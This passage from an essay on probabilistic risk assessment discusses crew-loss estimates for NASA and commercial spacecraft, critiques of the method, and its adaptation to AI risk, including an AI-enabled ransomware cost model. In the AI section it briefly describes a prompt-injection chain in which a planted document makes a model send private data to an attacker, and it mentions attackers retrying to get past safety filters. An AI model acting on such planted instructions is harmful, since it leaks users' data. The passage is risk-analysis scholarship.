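| Starliner, first crewed flight, 2024 | 1 in 295, loss of crew | Thrusters failed near the Space Station. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the crew came home in a Crew Dragon. |

None of the three flights ended in the outcome its estimate described, so strictly none contradicts its estimate, but the flights were still informative. Starliner's estimated risk was slightly lower than Crew Dragon's (1 in 295 against 1 in 276), and both met the limit of 1 in 270. The difference was far too small to mean anything, and after Starliner's flight few people would have ranked it as the safer of the two.

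A serious malfunction should change an analyst's risk estimate much more than a smooth flight does. Suppose that before a test flight she thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk of losing the crew is 1 in 295, and a 20% chance that it is five times higher. If the flight goes smoothly, Bayes' theorem lowers the 20% only to 19.8%. But suppose the flight has a malfunction as serious as Starliner's, which would happen on 1 flight in 30 if the lower risk were right and on 1 in 6 if the higher one were. She should then raise the 20% to 56%. These inputs are invented, but they show how much evidence is lost when such a flight is recorded only as "no loss of crew".

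The margin that Benjamin and colleagues propose can be applied to the three estimates. If the hidden risk equaled the calculated risk, Crew Dragon's 1 in 276 would become 1 in 138. If the hidden risk were four times the calculated risk, as for the early Shuttle, it would become about 1 in 55. Crew Dragon is probably closer to the lower figure for hidden risk, because SpaceX had flown a cargo version for years. Artemis I combined a new rocket with a capsule that had made only one short flight in an earlier form. For that mission, the early Shuttle's multiple would turn 1 in 125 into 1 in 25.

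### 808 flights

Crew Dragon had launched 19 crews by the end of 2025, and all of them came home. If the risk of losing a crew is 1 in 276 per flight, the chance of 19 safe flights was 93%. If the risk is five times higher, the chance was still 71%, so the record is only weak evidence for the lower risk.

To support a claim with 95% confidence, a vehicle needs a clean record so long that it would have had no more than a 5% chance of achieving it if the claim were false. For a risk of at most p per flight, the number of flights n must satisfy

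(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This comes to roughly three times the number in the claim.

| Claimed risk | Flights needed without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 89 |
| 1 in 40 | 119 |
| 1 in 125 | 373 |
| 1 in 270 | 808 |

At the Shuttle's average of 4.5 flights a year, 808 flights would take about 180 years. A single loss during those flights would raise the number required to about 1,280. The vehicle would also have to stay the same throughout, although engineers should change it and certainly would.

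Less evidence is needed to show that an estimate is wrong when the error is large. One loss in 25 flights was enough to discredit an estimate of 1 in 100,000. But an error of a factor of two or three can go undetected for an entire program, and it is large enough to determine whether a vehicle meets its risk limit.

Analysts can learn more, and sooner, from events that happen often. For example, they can compare the valve, thruster and sensor failures that the model predicts with those that occur in flight. Paté-Cornell and Dillon conclude from the Shuttle that near misses and partial failures are especially valuable before a system has had its first disaster. According to Johnson, the boosters had trouble sealing in hot gas on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger, including each of the last ten. These problems were evidence against the experts' estimate of 1 in 100,000 for a year before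 the joint failed.

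## Should NASA rely on the number, or publish it?

On March 12, 2026, NASA finished a two-day flight readiness review for Artemis II, which was to send four astronauts around the Moon on the first crewed flight of the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule. At the briefing afterwards, reporters repeatedly asked how dangerous the flight would be. "I wouldn't actually put a number on it," said Lori Glaze, the acting head of NASA's exploration systems directorate. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said NASA had worked on estimates of loss of crew and loss of mission, but "I'm not sure we understand what they mean", according to *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*

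NASA therefore had a model of the risk but would not disclose its result. Managers can use an estimate without publishing it, so an argument against doing one is not necessarily an argument against doing the other.

### What NASA said instead

Honeycutt's main reason was the lack of data, since the rocket had flown only once. He also said that such figures typically involve guesswork, as Wattles reported in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*. Honeycutt warned reporters not to reduce the mission to a single probability, according to Burnett in *NASA officials say Artemis II remains on track for April launch*.

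He did say that new rockets fail on their first flight about half the time, while a program that launches regularly might fail on about 1 in 50 of its second or third launches. Artemis II would fly about three and a half years after Artemis I, so he placed its risk between the two.

The range from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2 is very wide, and it describes the chance that a mission doesn't go as planned, which is different from the chance that the crew dies. The upper end is also doubtful for this rocket, because Cross and Vesely found that new US rockets from experienced developers failed only about 1 time in 10 on their first two flights.

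Journalists then tried to interpret these figures. Scientific American's *NASA says teams are 'go' for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt* put the chance of a flight exactly to plan at slightly better than 50%, although Honeycutt had said he thought NASA was in a much better position than that. *How risky* called his range consistent with 1 in 30, which is NASA's limit for a Moon landing, although Artemis II was not going to land.

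### The heat shield argument

NASA defended Orion's heat shield, the most disputed part of the spacecraft, without quoting a probability. On Artemis I, the shield had worn away unexpectedly in more than 100 places, according to NASA OIG (2024). Engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. The Artemis II capsule already had a shield of the same material, and NASA kept it but changed the re-entry path to shorten the time at high temperature.

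Chang describes the analysis behind that decision in *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission*. Engineers assumed that if any block of the shield reached a certain temperature, it would crack and lose a whole layer, exposing the next layer to even more heat. In repeated simulations of different re-entries, enough of the shield survived. They also studied the loss of an entire block and found that the structure underneath would keep the cabin intact.

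This reasoning resembles a safety case. NASA claimed that the crew would survive and supported the claim with assumptions it believed were worse than reality. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut NASA recruited to review the work, accepted the argument. Paul Hill led an independent team that also checked it. Hill told The Planetary Society in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* that he had expected to reject NASA's explanation and was happily surprised.

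Charlie Camarda, another former astronaut and an expert on heat shields, was not persuaded. He and Olivas agreed that NASA had no physics-based model of the cracking. Camarda concluded that NASA could not know the worst case. He guessed that the crew had a 95% chance of returning safely.

A PRA would have needed the same missing physics, so it could not have settled the dispute. But it would have required NASA's analysts to state how likely they thought the shield was to behave worse than their worst case. Readers had only Camarda's hunch about that likelihood.

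### Is orbital debris the biggest danger?

Honeycutt also doubted his own agency's ranking of the dangers of human spaceflight. NASA's models put meteoroids and orbital debris first, but he pointed out that the last two "bad events", presumably Challenger and Columbia, had happened "going uphill". (Columbia broke up during re-entry, from damage it had suffered during launch.) Others at NASA also thought first of the violent phases of flight. Daleo reports in FLYING magazine that officials and the crew named ascent, engine burns and re-entry as the most hazardous. In *NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman on Artemis Budget*, Payload asked Isaacman about the flight's most stressful moments, and he named ascent and the first 24 hours in orbit.

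Two accidents are too few to disprove the ranking. In 2009, NASA attributed 31% of the Shuttle's risk to meteoroids and orbital debris. If that share was right, the chance that neither of two accidents would be caused by them was 0.69 × 0.69, or 48%.

A better reason for Honeycutt's doubt, though, is what the models omit. Analysts can estimate the number of particles in orbit fairly systematically, but they may not know how the parts of a new rocket will affect one another during launch. Suppose a PRA estimates the risk from debris at 1 in 300 and the risk from ascent at 1 in 500. If dangers that nobody has modelled double the ascent risk, it becomes 1 in 250 and exceeds the debris risk.

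NASA's 2004 requirement on PRA said that comparisons between risks are more useful than their absolute values, which is probably the most common defence of the method. The debris ranking shows the limit of this defence, because a comparison is reliable when the same errors affect both estimates, and the errors in a debris model are largely unrelated to those in an engine model.

Craig, Berry and colleagues, in *NASA Exploration Mission 2 Mission Design*, describe a safer use of the debris estimates, which is to compare options. After NASA switched the flight that became Artemis II to a less powerful version of the rocket, they planned it by weighing debris risk against the number of launch opportunities. Suppose one flight path has a debris risk of 1 in 300 and another 1 in 400. If space contains twice as many dangerous particles as the model assumes, the risks become 1 in 150 and 1 in 200,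 but the second path is still safer.

Even here, the planners can't ignore the absolute values. The safer path saves 1 crew in 1,200 flights under the original model and 1 in 600 under the corrected one. If it also rules out several launch days a month, they need to know which figure is right to judge whether the added safety is worth the delay.

### What one safe flight shows

Artemis II launched on April 1, according to NASA, and the crew returned safely about ten days later. The result says very little about the risk they had taken. If the chance of losing the crew was 1 in 50, a safe return had a probability of 0.98. If it was 1 in 10, the NASA auditors' figure for the Apollo Moon missions, the probability was 0.90. The ratio is

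0.98 / 0.90 = 1.09

An analyst who thought the two risks equally likely before the flight should now favour the lower one by only 52% to 48%. She would need 36 safe flights in a row to favour it by 20 to 1.

For the same reason, the safe landing is little evidence against Camarda's hunch. A safe return was only about 5% more probable with a perfect shield than with one that had a 1 in 20 chance of disaster. The shield's condition afterwards is much better evidence, because a shield that had come close to failing would probably have shown signs of it. NASA (2026) reported in October that further analysis had confirmed that the shield performed as expected. That finding supports the engineers who predicted it, but it does not apply directly to later flights, because NASA has changed the material for them to let gas escape more easily.

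The flight also produced some alarming moments:

- Shortly after an engine burn that raised the low point of Orion's orbit, the ground briefly stopped receiving data from the crew and the spacecraft.
- Reid Wiseman, the commander, described a leak in the service module's propulsion system as something that could have been a very serious problem, according to Perfil's *El comandante Reid Weisman reveló* (2026).
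- A warning of a suspected cabin leak came 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. Victor Glover, the pilot, later said that receiving it five minutes later could have changed everything, as Dobrijevic (2026) reports in *Cabin leak suspected*.

To learn from these events, analysts have to compare them with what the PRA predicted. A propulsion leak is unremarkable if the estimated chance was 1 in 10, but if it was 1 in 1,000, something is probably wrong with the model. NASA has published findings about the hardware since the flight, but it does not appear to have released its estimate of the risk to the crew.

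### Does a number create false confidence?

Critics of PRA worry that a precise figure makes managers feel they understand a danger when they do not. Dillon, Klein and colleagues (2019) share part of this concern. In *Valuing Rigor in the Risk Management Process*, they warn that a model with poor inputs can produce false confidence or lead a project to spend money on unnecessary fixes.

Paté-Cornell (2025) argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that doing without a number is usually worse. A manager who calls a risk "small" mixes the facts with her own attitude to danger, and nobody can compare her judgment with a colleague's. The manager may also overlook that one event, such as a storm, can disable several systems together. Dillon and colleagues illustrate how vague words can be with a 1951 example, in which Sherman Kent, who was working with the CIA, asked members of the Board of National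 Estimates what they meant by a "serious possibility" and got answers ranging from 20% to 80%.

NASA's ICESat-2 satellite project faced this problem. The satellite's main instrument carried two lasers, one of them a backup. One laser failed during development, and engineers saw a serious possibility that the other would fail too. They had no good way to calculate the probability, so the project assumed it was high enough to justify the cost of a replacement. That was a reasonable decision without a PRA, but this approach works only when a project can afford the fix. A manager who faces ten such risks and has money to address only three has to rank them somehow.

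The Shuttle's history mostly favours Paté-Cornell on this point. Before Challenger, managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, which was an opinion, while one early formal study had already estimated it at 1 in 35. But another early study estimated it at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, so formal analysis could also be overconfident.

Honeycutt's complaint about scarce data has a precedent in the study of the Shuttle's heat tiles. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck put the risk from tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per mission. According to Paté-Cornell, one reviewer rejected the study because it was not based on "data", by which he meant records of missions lost because of the tiles. No mission had yet been lost that way. She replies that analysts can use data about the parts before the whole system has failed. The loss of Columbia showed that waiting for records of lost missions can lead to deaths,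 although it did not show that 1 in 1,000 was the right figure.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson of MIT argues, more fundamentally, that PRA treats an accident as a chain of failures, but that accidents in complex systems can happen even when every part works as designed. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's software probably registered a real jolt as touchdown.

Leveson's theory, known as STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the people and machines that control a system fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not anything has broken. Her method of hazard analysis, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Applied to the lander, they would run as follows:

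1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The lander could hit the ground too fast.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The software commands the engines and receives signals from the sensors on the legs. Engineers and managers on the ground control the software through its requirements and tests.
3. **Find the unsafe commands.** For each command, analysts ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop or continue it for too long. Shutting off the engines is dangerous while the lander is in the air.
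4. **Ask why a controller might give such a command.** The software could wrongly "believe" that it had landed, for instance because the legs jolted as they unfolded.

The example benefits from hindsight, but Leveson's group has also tested STPA against an existing analysis. *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues, 2014) applies STPA to the H-II Transfer Vehicle, a Japanese cargo ship that supplied the Space Station, and compares the results with the fault trees that engineers had used to design and certify the ship. STPA found every hazardous scenario in the fault trees, as well as causes they had missed.

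The ship's arrival gives an example of the kind of cause it is used to find. The ship had to stop firing its thrusters before the Station's robotic arm could grab it. If the crew commanded the thrusters off and then took too long with the arm, the ship could drift out of position even though all the equipment was working.

This is evidence that fault trees miss some causes, but Leveson, who invented STPA, helped run the comparison. It also tested STPA against fault trees alone, while a full PRA includes event trees and human error. And a longer list of causes does not show which ones matter. STPA assigns no probabilities, so a manager who can fix only five of fifty causes has to choose by other means. Leveson would not consider this a defect. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that people may understand and communicate risk better in ways other than PRA.

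The method's defenders concede much of the criticism. George Apostolakis, who helped write NASA's 2002 guide, acknowledged in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004) that risk assessments handled human errors during accidents, software failures, safety culture, and design and manufacturing errors badly or not at all. He defended the method as an addition to traditional safety engineering. A PRA can reveal combinations of failures that engineers would otherwise miss, and managers can then weigh its results alongside rules such as failure tolerance.

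Dillon and colleagues note that undetected problems often lie at the interfaces between systems, but that a model of all of them quickly becomes too complex to be useful. They cite a Department of Homeland Security model of biological attacks, which the National Academies criticised because it needed far more expert estimates than the available knowledge could support. It seems more practical to use STPA to look for dangerous interactions and add only the important ones to the PRA, at least where somebody can defend a probability.

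### Can the model include managers?

Leveson's criticism extends to management, because the managers who set budgets and deadlines are also part of the control structure. Paté-Cornell's answer is a method called SAM (system, actions and management). Analysts start with an ordinary PRA of the hardware. They then identify which actions by operators and technicians change each failure probability, and finally which management decisions affect those actions.

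Suppose a valve fails once in 1,000 uses after careful maintenance and three times in 1,000 after rushed maintenance. If technicians rush 10% of the time, the average failure probability is 0.0012. If a tighter schedule makes them rush 40% of the time, it rises to 0.0018. Analysts can put that 50% increase into the PRA and calculate how much the tighter schedule changes the risk of losing the crew.

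Paté-Cornell and her colleagues used this approach to study deaths and brain damage from anaesthesia, which happened in roughly 1 operation in 10,000. They found that distraction and lack of competence mattered more than drug and alcohol abuse by anaesthetists, which had prompted the study but was not a major cause. They estimated that formal recertification would reduce the risk by 23–29%, yearly simulator training by 16%, better supervision of trainees by 14%, and shorter hours by 6%.

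The result is a good reason to calculate risks, since the hospitals had been most worried about the wrong problem. But the percentages are based partly on expert opinion, and the figure for simulator training is based on the assumption that the training works. SAM is also limited to cases where analysts already know how a decision could lead to a failure. It can show that rushed maintenance makes a valve less reliable, but it would not have revealed that the Mars Polar Lander's software relied on a misleading signal.

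### Estimates just inside the limit

A risk limit gives analysts a reason to produce an estimate that meets it. The estimates for Crew Dragon and Starliner, 1 in 276 and 1 in 295, were only about 2% and 8% below the limit of 1 in 270. The uncertainty in such estimates is far larger than those margins.

This pattern may have an innocent explanation. A company that must meet a limit of 1 in 270 will improve its spacecraft until the estimate passes, then spend its money elsewhere. But analysts could also have reached the limit by choosing more favourable assumptions. The final figures look the same in both cases, but a reviewer could check earlier versions of the PRA to see whether the estimate fell because engineers changed the hardware or because analysts changed an input.

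Pressure can also distort the data before they reach an analyst. Two members of Dillon's team attended a NASA forum where people described what the Shuttle program was like shortly before the Columbia accident. They said the culture encouraged people to deal with anomalies without entering them in the tracking systems, because reported anomalies could threaten the launch schedule. Even an honest analyst working from those records would have underestimated the risk.

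NASA's main protections are independent peer review, which Apostolakis also considers essential, and the division of work in a safety case, where the company that calculates the risk does not set the limit it must meet. Both should help catch favourable assumptions, but they are less effective against problems that nobody recorded.

### How much is the total worth?

Leveson and the defenders of PRA agree that analysts will miss some scenarios, that a low estimate does not prove a spacecraft safe, and that engineers benefit from searching systematically for ways it could fail. They disagree about whether adding up the probabilities of the known scenarios is worthwhile when the unknown ones may account for most of the risk.

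Most formal estimates of the Shuttle's risk after Challenger were fairly close to the actual loss rate, which is some evidence that NASA can rely on the number, although two losses are too few for a precise check. The evidence is much weaker for new vehicles, where the unknown share of the risk is largest.

Evidence on whether managers find PRA useful is also mixed. Dillon and colleagues asked ten project managers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center to rate 13 ways of identifying risks from 1 to 5. PRA came last, with an average of 2.7. Trade studies, in which engineers compare technical options, came first with 4.3. The sample was tiny, and NASA typically pays for a full PRA only on large projects, so some of the managers may have had little need for one. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that the method's value is obvious to the people it is meant to help.

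Dillon and colleagues recommend PRA for complex, high-stakes missions with good input data. Artemis II was complex and high-stakes, but by Honeycutt's account it lacked the data. Dillon's team also uses illustrative costs to compare a $15,000 risk management effort with a more thorough $100,000 one that finds more problems early. On those figures, the $100,000 effort is the better choice once the chance of a serious hidden problem exceeds about 6%, and few engineers would put the chance lower than that for a new crewed spacecraft.

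### The case for publishing

Wattles notes that NASA shared such estimates in the Shuttle era and for many missions since, including the 1 in 125 for Artemis I. NASA broke with that practice by not publishing one for Artemis II, the first Artemis mission to carry a crew.

The crew did not depend on publication, because they joined the readiness review by video and heard the discussion of the heat shield. When Honeycutt invited dissent, nobody raised any. The argument for disclosure is that the public and Congress pay for the flights but cannot attend the review. They also have reason not to rely entirely on what NASA chooses to release. According to Chang, photographs of the damaged Artemis I heat shield were not public until the Inspector General published them in May 2024, about a year and a half after the flight.

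The best argument against disclosure is that people will misread the figure. Readers of WASH-1400 mistook a calculated frequency for a measured one, and journalists would probably leave any range that NASA attached to its estimate out of their headlines. Publication could also increase the pressure on analysts to produce a reassuring result. These are real drawbacks, but withholding the figure did not prevent confusion. The public instead got 1 in 2 from the history of new rockets, 1 in 30 from a different mission, and 1 in 20 from a critic's hunch.

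Secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether the estimates are any good. NASA released its estimates for the Shuttle, which is the only reason outsiders can compare them with the program's two losses. An estimate that NASA publishes after a flight is less useful, because someone could have revised it after learning the outcome.

On balance, NASA should publish its estimates before launch, though not as a single number. It could give the mean with its range, the limit it is meant to satisfy, the largest contributors to the risk, and a plain account of what the analysts left out. It could also include Honeycutt's doubts about debris and the predicted chances of lesser problems, such as a propulsion leak or a cabin alarm. Engineers outside NASA could have checked those predictions as soon as Artemis II returned.

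## Can the same method assess the risks of AI systems?

In 2025 research groups began publishing versions of PRA for general-purpose AI, such as large language models that can write, program and operate computers. One version, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, surveys everything a model might do and sorts the dangers into broad bands. Another, from the research organisation SaferAI, covers a few kinds of cyberattack and estimates the damage in dollars. The field still rests on a small number of research publications, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper from September 2026.

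### A broad search with coarse numbers

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of a model's features, which covers its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its tools and access, and the parts of society or nature it could harm. For each feature, the assessor imagines the highest level plausible for this model, holds everything else fixed, and asks what new harm becomes possible. She looks for harm from failure, such as a wrong diagnosis given to a patient, and from success, such as correct instructions given to a criminal.

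She then writes each danger as a chain of events. In one example, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions among the files a model consults. The model retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker. Assessors can work forward from a feature, as in an event tree, or backward from a harm, as in a fault tree.

For misuse, a simple version of the calculation is

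P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

With invented values of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, the result is 1 in 1,000. Evidence for each step can come from tests, theory or expert judgement. The assessor places the result in one of nine likelihood bands, which run from at least 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. The assessor also chooses one of six severity levels, up to a global catastrophe. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

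The output is a report card with the highest risk level found for each group of features. NASA would instead add up the probabilities of the scenarios. If 20 separate scenarios could each cause the same catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the total is about 1 in 50, but the report card would still show the level for 1 in 1,000. Wisakanto and colleagues use the maximum so that mild scenarios do not dilute the worst one, as they would in an average. Adding the probabilities would also avoid this problem.

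When the paper appeared, the tool was a spreadsheet in early user testing. Wisakanto and colleagues report favourable comments from risk experts but leave case studies of particular AI systems for later. It is therefore not yet clear whether two teams would give the same model similar scores.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give up breadth for detail. They combined types of attacker, target and method, removed the unrealistic and duplicate combinations, and kept nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one they calculate

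annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, using crime reports, company surveys and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks in two tests, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). No formula connects a test score to a crime rate, so experts have to estimate the relationship. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, cites the nuclear industry's use of expert judgement as a precedent.

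Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Each expert gave about 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used "simulated experts", a language model playing five characters such as a malware analyst. They also ran the simulation on the scenario the human experts had assessed. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but those of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger rise in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large.

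With the AI available in October 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing, and fell for state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' responses suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates, which lowered the averages. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of their exact figures for decisions.

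### One ransomware scenario, step by step

In the scenario that the human experts assessed, a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a known flaw in its internet-facing software. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

Murray and colleagues start with about 700 groups and individuals who use ransomware supplied by larger criminal organisations. They assume that 200 of these are gangs of ten, that 40% of the gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both copy and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine gangs, which they round to ten.

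The model assumes that a gang attempts 200 attacks a year. A calculation based on the gang's staffing gives about 150, while records of successful attacks suggest 350 and the income a gang would need suggests 400. The figure of 350 assumes that 10% of attempts succeed, but the model's own success rate is 6.4%, which would raise the figure to about 550.

An attack succeeds only if the gang completes every step. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have worked.

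| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Break in | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Find the important systems and files | 85% |
| Spread to other computers | 65% |
| Gather the data | 90% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% |
| Copy the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% |
| **All nine steps** | **6.4%** |

About 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000, so the expected ransom is $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000, for a total of about $0.8 million. The annual damage without AI is then

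10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million

The table below compares this with the simulated experts' most likely values for attackers who use AI. The last row multiplies the factors in the same way.

| Factor | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that all nine steps succeed | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
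| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| **Annual damage** | **$102 million** | **about $260 million** | **about $590 million** |

No single factor changes much, but together the changes raise the damage in the middle column about two and a half times. That column is out of date because developers have since released more capable models.

Murray and colleagues also ran a Monte Carlo simulation over the whole range of each factor. For the AI of October 2025, it gives a most likely annual damage of $103 million. This isn't comparable with the $102 million above, which comes from a different calculation, so the closeness of the two figures doesn't mean that AI makes no difference. Multiplying many uncertain factors can give a most likely total far below the product of their most likely values. The simulation's 90% range runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a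 ratio of about 200, compared with 65 for the hydrazine leak.

The model also treats an attack as harmless unless the gang completes every step. On these figures, gangs would copy the data but fail to encrypt the files in 1.6% of attempts, or once for every four complete successes. Those victims would still have to clean up their systems, and some might pay. But the recovery costs may be too high, because they come from a survey that asked companies about their most significant attack.

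### What carries over

The chain of steps and the written assumptions transfer well from spacecraft to AI. A police analyst who thinks far more than 200 gangs of this kind exist can change that number and see the effect. The steps also show which abilities to test. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study, points out that a risk model can reveal a bottleneck, a step at which attackers without AI usually fail. In the ransomware example, an AI that guaranteed success at gathering data would raise the overall chance of success by only a ninth, while one that guaranteed success at running malicious code would double it.

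Component failure rates do not carry over to AI systems. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can easily divide a neural network this way. They therefore make estimates for the steps of a scenario instead of the parts of a machine, and use wide bands to avoid false precision. Murray and colleagues rely on expert estimates with ranges.

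These replies work best for harms that have happened before, such as ransomware attacks. Murray and colleagues say analysts would need a different approach for an entirely new kind of threat. NASA's engineers, by contrast, can test a new spacecraft's valves or look up how similar ones have performed.

The experts' judgements also varied in quality. One of the nine gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was only a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked that figure. Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. NASA's guide makes the same argument for written priors, but in both cases experts can agree on a wrong number. Wisakanto and colleagues want researchers to check such judgements against later evidence where possible.

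The worst outcomes raise a further problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Probability times severity would then be infinite too, so a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophe would look no better than a 1 in 10 chance. Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk and the bands on the report card both avoid this by keeping probability and damage separate. Wisakanto and colleagues add that for such harms, the scale and a reasoned case that they could happen matter more than a precise probability. Those are enough to justify taking the danger seriously, but someone deciding whether to release a model would still want to know whether the chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

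### Models that change and attackers who adapt

An assessment of an AI model can go out of date when the developer releases a new version. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend repeating it after any major update or newly discovered exploit, much as NASA updates a "living" PRA. Murray and colleagues tie their estimates to test scores, so an analyst can enter a new model's scores without asking the experts again. This saves months of work, but only until models solve the hardest tasks in the tests. The crime figures also change quickly. In the survey used for the recovery costs, the average cost for companies of all sizes fell from $2.83 million to $1.53 million in a year.

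Unlike hydrazine, people who misuse a model also respond to obstacles. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that if testers get past a model's safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use that figure as partial evidence for one step of a scenario. But a criminal can try again, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 83%. Wisakanto and colleagues do tell assessors to consider how many opportunities an attacker has, and in this case the number of tries matters more than the test result.

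Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards. They say a later version could include the probability of gaining access as another factor. They also leave out new defences, since they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders do. Both choices raise the estimates, so the results are closer to a description of what AI could do for criminals if nobody responded than to a forecast.

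The model itself may also meet its objectives in ways its designers did not foresee. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic during operation. Their survey includes this kind of danger, while the nine cyber scenarios cover only misuse by people.

### Many copies, one flaw

Thousands of organisations may use the same model, and every copy has the same flaws, so one flaw can produce a common cause failure. If a hospital had three copies of one model check each prescription, the second and third checks might catch almost no errors that the first missed.

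Of the objections to transferring PRA to AI, the one about shared failures has the weakest answer so far. NASA's analysts can at least borrow records of such failures from nuclear plants, but neither AI method has comparable data. Wisakanto and colleagues describe how shared errors could spread, for example if many healthcare providers adopted similar models that were biased against the same patients. But they do not offer a way to calculate the probability, and they say better methods for correlated failures across AI systems are crucial.

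### Has anyone set a numerical limit?

NASA limits the risk of losing a crew to 1 in 270 on some missions, and Wisakanto and colleagues cite aviation requirements that keep catastrophic failures below 1 in a billion per flight hour. No major AI developer or regulator appears to apply a comparable limit on the probability of a given harm. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers most often use capability thresholds, adding protections when a model reaches a certain level of ability, for instance at hacking. These thresholds do not specify how likely or severe the harm would be. Murray and colleagues object that, as a result, nobody can tell how much the protections reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient.

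Many developers also judge a model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to a baseline, but they use different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that the total risk could rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. For example, if each release raised the total risk by 5%, no single release would look alarming, but the risk would double after about 15 releases.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes replacing verbal thresholds with probabilities from Bayesian networks, which link uncertain events and update their probabilities as evidence arrives. It interprets California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, as requiring developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk. But a measurable threshold doesn't have to be a probability. It could also be a score on a hacking test.

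The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to calling for a PRA. The European Commission released it on July 10, 2025, as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to Georgetown University's research centre CSET. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that companies following the code must model the pathways through which a serious risk from their AI model could lead to harm. They must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm. These estimates can be in numbers, rough numerical bands or words, so a company could describe a catastrophe as "unlikely" without giving a probability.

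Murray and colleagues hope that regulators will eventually set limits in terms of expected harm. Their ransomware scenario shows how hard such a limit would be to enforce today. If a regulator allowed $500 million of damage a year from such attacks, the limit would fall well inside the simulation's range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, so a developer and its critics could both cite the model when arguing over whether the limit had been met.
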